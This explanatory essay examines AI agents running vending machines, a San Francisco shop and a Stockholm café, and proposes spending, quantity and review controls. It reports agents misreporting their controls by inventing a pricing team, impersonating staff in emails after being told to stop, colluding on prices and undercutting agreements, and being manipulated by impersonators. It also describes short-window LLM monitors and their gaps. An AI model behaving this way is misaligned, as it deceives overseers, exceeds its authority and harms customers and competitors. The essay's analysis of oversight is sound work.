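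Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and several changes to the set-up:

- the inventory system always showed what the shop had paid for each item;
- the agent had instructions to research the price and delivery time before it answered a request for a new product;
- it could collect payment before ordering the goods.

The agent still had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to make every purchase.

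Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. The checks tended to produce more realistic prices and delivery times, with higher prices and longer waits.

No one can tell how much each change helped, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. By then the project had two machines in San Francisco and others in New York and London, so Anthropic could have tested the effect of showing the agent purchase costs by showing them at some machines and hiding them at others.

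The changes also differ in how strongly they constrain the agent. Visible costs give the agent better information, but they don't stop it from selling at a loss. The required price check was an instruction, which an agent can fail to follow, as the return of the discount codes showed. The human purchase step was the only hard limit, and it wasn't new.

Anthropic has released several newer models since these three, so the particular mistakes may not recur. But any agent with the same powers could get around a price limit in the same ways.

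### An AI "CEO" as approver

In the second phase, Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. It set sales targets and told the shopkeeper that all financial decisions needed the manager's approval and that every price needed a margin of at least 50%. At that margin, an item that costs $10 has to be priced at $20 or more.

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

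The fall in discounts may therefore have saved no money. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $5 and 10 refunds of $20 each month, at a total cost of $700. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which also cost $700. A manager who tracks only discounts would think the shop was saving $400 a month.

Some customers who asked for a refund may have deserved one, so these figures don't prove that every approval was wrong. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of the manager. It explains that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

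Suppose the shopkeeper agrees to 30% of bad requests. If an approver has the same error rate but makes its mistakes independently, 9% of bad requests succeed. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the shopkeeper, the figure stays at 30% and the approval step achieves nothing. Two copies of one model will probably be somewhere in between. Human approvers have faults too, as the Zara and Zalando studies showed, but they are less likely to share the shopkeeper's. Persuasion has no effect on a few lines of code that add up the week's refunds.

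Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes three agents, one of them the CEO, and reports that in months of operation neither of the other two tried to overrule or sidestep the CEO. An approver with better judgment might therefore have worked.

Another agent, which made custom clothing and other merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic thinks the clear division of work helped by letting the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drinks. This is a reason to give each agent fewer powers, which also makes it easier to list what each one could do wrong.

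### What a person at the purchase step catches

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had sold over $14,000 of goods to more than 500 people, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

Requiring a person to place orders prevented some expensive mistakes. In one case, somebody impersonated an Andon Labs employee and the agent agreed to resell laptops for $5 each, but no laptops changed hands. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent asked a university to license research software to its vending business.

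The purchase step doesn't help when the agent gives away something the shop can create without buying it. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay that $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, about 3.5 times the total sales of all seven machines. The agent later asked the company for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion, so the shop probably never bore most of the loss. A $100 limit on each customer's credit balance would have prevented the sale.

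Andon Labs also used language models to watch the agents. To save money, the company had each model read only a short stretch of messages, with some overlap between stretches. These models often couldn't tell whether an agent's claims were true, so the company periodically gave longer records to another model. The longer review can find problems that develop slowly, but only after the fact.

A firm can't rely on the agent's own description of its controls, either. One agent invented a pricing team of four people when asked who made sure prices were fair, and claimed that at least two roles reviewed every price change. The firm should instead check for approvals in a log that the agent can't edit.

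Escalation can also go wrong while the agent waits. Andon Labs' staff handled refunds by hand, and when they were slow to respond to some requests, the CEO agent treated the delay as a catastrophe and filled its records with useless notes and tasks. An ordinary pricing algorithm needs only a default price while it waits, but a firm using an agent also has to decide what else the agent may do in the meantime, such as telling the customer when to expect an answer and then working on something else.

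### A shop in San Francisco

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run. In its launch post for a shop in San Francisco, it wrote that running vending machines had become "too easy for them now" (quoted in Feedbagel, *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*). The shop, Andon Market, has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and its agent, Luna, received $100,000 and a corporate credit card (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). SFist (2026) reports that Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that its only parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit.

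The agent's powers include hiring staff, setting prices, managing stock and dealing with suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). It opened the shop but failed to schedule any staff for the first day. It also bought too many candles (Bloomberg, 2026, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*). In August it decided to fire an employee (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), so the agent doesn't have sole control over anyone's livelihood.

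Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without people, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure of its strategy. If this is accurate, the agent chooses when to escalate, so it will never escalate a mistake it doesn't recognize, such as a fifth order of candles. The triggers described earlier, such as a large order or a new product, work whether or not the agent notices a mistake.

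Little information is available on the shop's finances. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays the news site SFGate's account of a September visit, under a headline that describes the shop as "losing money fast". The rent alone makes a profit difficult. At a 50% margin, the shop needs sales of $15,000 a month, or about $500 a day, to cover the rent before paying the staff. If the rent comes out of the $100,000, the money will last just over 13 months even with no other costs. The founders picked the site and said from the start that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative, so losses there are weak evidence about the agent's ability.

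### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. The company told Mona to try to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details itself, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). The agent arranged electricity, internet and permits for food and outdoor seating, advertised for staff, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

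Its orders were less successful. They included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a very small café. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that need fresh ones, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026). The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

By May the café had sold over $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, says needless supplies used up over three-quarters of the budget. AP reports that much of the money went on one-time set-up costs, which is more plausible because napkins and eggs are cheap. Many new cafés lose money in their first month, and there is no similar café with a human manager for comparison.

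Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that the agent over-ordered because of its limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at one time. When an old order is no longer in that text, the agent can't take it into account. This could explain repeated orders, but not why the agent bought eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

### Would a spending cap have prevented the errors?

The reports don't give the prices of these orders. Suppose napkins cost 2 cents each, gloves 5 cents, eggs 40 cents and canned tomatoes $3 a kilogram. The napkins would then cost $120, the gloves $150, the eggs $48 and the tomatoes about $68. The total would be $386, less than 2% of the budget. A cap of $200 per order would have allowed all four, and a cap low enough to block the eggs would probably have blocked the daily bread as well.

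The total budget limits how much Andon Labs can lose, as long as the bank or payment system enforces it. If the $100,000 limit in San Francisco is only an instruction, it gives less protection than a card with that limit.

A limit on quantity would work better for the café's mistakes. Let x be the stock on hand, o the amount already on order, q the new order, u the normal weekly use and W the number of weeks the café wants to cover. The rule is

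x + o + q ≤ W × u.

If the café serves 30 people a day and each uses two napkins, it needs 420 napkins a week. With W at 4, the rule lets it hold at most 1,680, while an order of 6,000 would last over three months. The system reads x and o from its records, so the rule still works when the agent has forgotten an earlier order. No dish on the menu uses eggs or canned tomatoes, so u is zero for both and any order for them goes to a person.

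Under the rule, a café that is still planning its menu would escalate almost everything it buys, because every new product starts with no recorded use. The shop's candles are a harder case because they are a normal product for a gift shop. A small first order would limit the damage until sales data arrive.

Caps don't help when the agent orders too little. On some days the café's agent ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the ordering deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A standing order for a normal day's bread, which goes out unless the agent changes it, would prevent most of these shortages.

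Other errors involve no spending. The agent sent emails to the alcohol licensing authority in the name of an Andon Labs employee. After staff told it to stop, it did so again in a colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Holding every email to a public authority until a person has read it would be more reliable than an instruction.

### Vending-Bench: a simulated year

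Comparing models in real shops is slow, and the shops differ too much for the comparison to be fair. Andon Labs therefore also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent's score is the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's independent description, *Vending-Bench 2*, explains that the agent has to manage stock, prices, delayed deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who may try to exploit it, and that each published score is the average of five runs.

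Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in a July 2026 report, $11,182, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, though no person's result in the simulation is behind that figure. The best model earned about 18% of the estimate.

Vending-Bench scores haven't risen with every new model. Claude Opus 4.7 held the record in June 2026, although Anthropic had released two newer models by then. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than the earlier Opus and Sonnet models. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and often left its vending machine mostly empty. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". A $500 cap on payments to any supplier that hadn't yet delivered would have blocked most of that payment.

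Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs set it to reason less. At the highest setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning text, which filled its context window and forced it to condense its history more than twice as often. The company hypothesizes that this made the model forget more, and Petersson suspects the same weakness in the café.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the next model, Claude Fable 5, also scored below Opus 4.7, whatever the reasoning setting.

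### Price agreements between agents

In the Arena version of the simulation, several agents run competing machines in the same place and can email each other, trade and transfer money. Some of them agree on prices. Claude Opus 4.6 organized an agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism.

In the July 2026 round, each agent knew that the others were AI systems but not which models they were. Each paid $1.50 per drink. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

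A seller can make more money by slightly undercutting its rivals. Suppose three sellers each pay $1.50 a bottle, and customers buy 90 bottles a day, always at the lowest price. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If one charges $2.14 instead, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, at least until the others respond.

According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished that round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that figure matches Opus 5's average score when it runs the simulation alone, so the article probably confuses the two tests.

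Limits on each seller's own price don't detect these agreements. If a drink costs the seller $1.50 and the permitted range is $1.60 to $3, the agreed price of $2.15 is allowed. Opus 4.8 raised its main drinks prices by about 34% after joining an agreement. A rate limit of 5% a day would have delayed that rise by only six days. An anchored limit of 25% would have stopped it partway, but would still allow an agreement on a smaller rise.

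In these simulations the agents proposed and confirmed agreements in plain language, so a firm could find such agreements by searching its agent's emails. It could also block its agent from contacting competitors, since a shop rarely needs to. Blocking messages wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the simulations by Hansen and colleagues showed that much simpler software can settle at high prices without any communication.

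How often a model colludes is uncertain. In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price agreements. Opus 4.8 accepted some and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Collusion didn't guarantee success, since Fable 5 finished last of the three. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time.

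These results come from a simulation with no real customers or competition law, and the models often wrote that they were in one. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.8 treated price coordination as something the simulation allowed. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". This second example makes the behaviour harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules. A rate of 9 in 12 doesn't predict what an agent would do in a real shop, where its competitors are mostly people, but it is a good reason to check the agent's messages before relying on its judgment.

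### How much autonomy should an agent have?

One argument for wider autonomy is that agents have improved. At Project Vend, weeks with losses became rare within a year, and the best score in simulation has risen. The agents in San Francisco and Stockholm handled much of the work of opening a business, including permits and supplier accounts.

Close supervision is also expensive. If an agent makes 60 decisions a day and each review costs $5, reviewing all of them costs $300 a day, more than the café's sales of roughly $250 a day in its first weeks. A business that small can't afford to have a person approve every order of milk, and most mistakes in such orders are cheap to correct. Anthropic also warns that overly restrictive guardrails would limit an agent's economic potential.

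The objection is that averages hide the worst outcomes. A $49,000 credit sale can cancel years of small profits, yet it might not appear in five simulated runs. In most of the offices with vending machines, customers also enjoyed testing the agent, so the losses look worse than they would be in an ordinary shop. But a shop open to the public will eventually attract people with a stronger motive than fun for testing it. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded one machine to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot.

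The rising scores are also a weaker argument than they look, because progress has been uneven. A firm that tested Opus 4.7, widened the limits and then switched to Opus 4.8 would have given more freedom to a model that was worse at running a shop. Whenever a firm changes models, it should return to the narrower limits and repeat its tests before widening the limits again.

The two cases conflict less if the firm sets autonomy separately for each kind of action. The agent could reorder milk or refund $20 on its own, within a weekly total. A person would first review any new supplier, contract for next month or message to a competitor, because any of these can cost far more than a review. If only three of the 60 daily decisions need review, the reviews cost $15 a day instead of $300.
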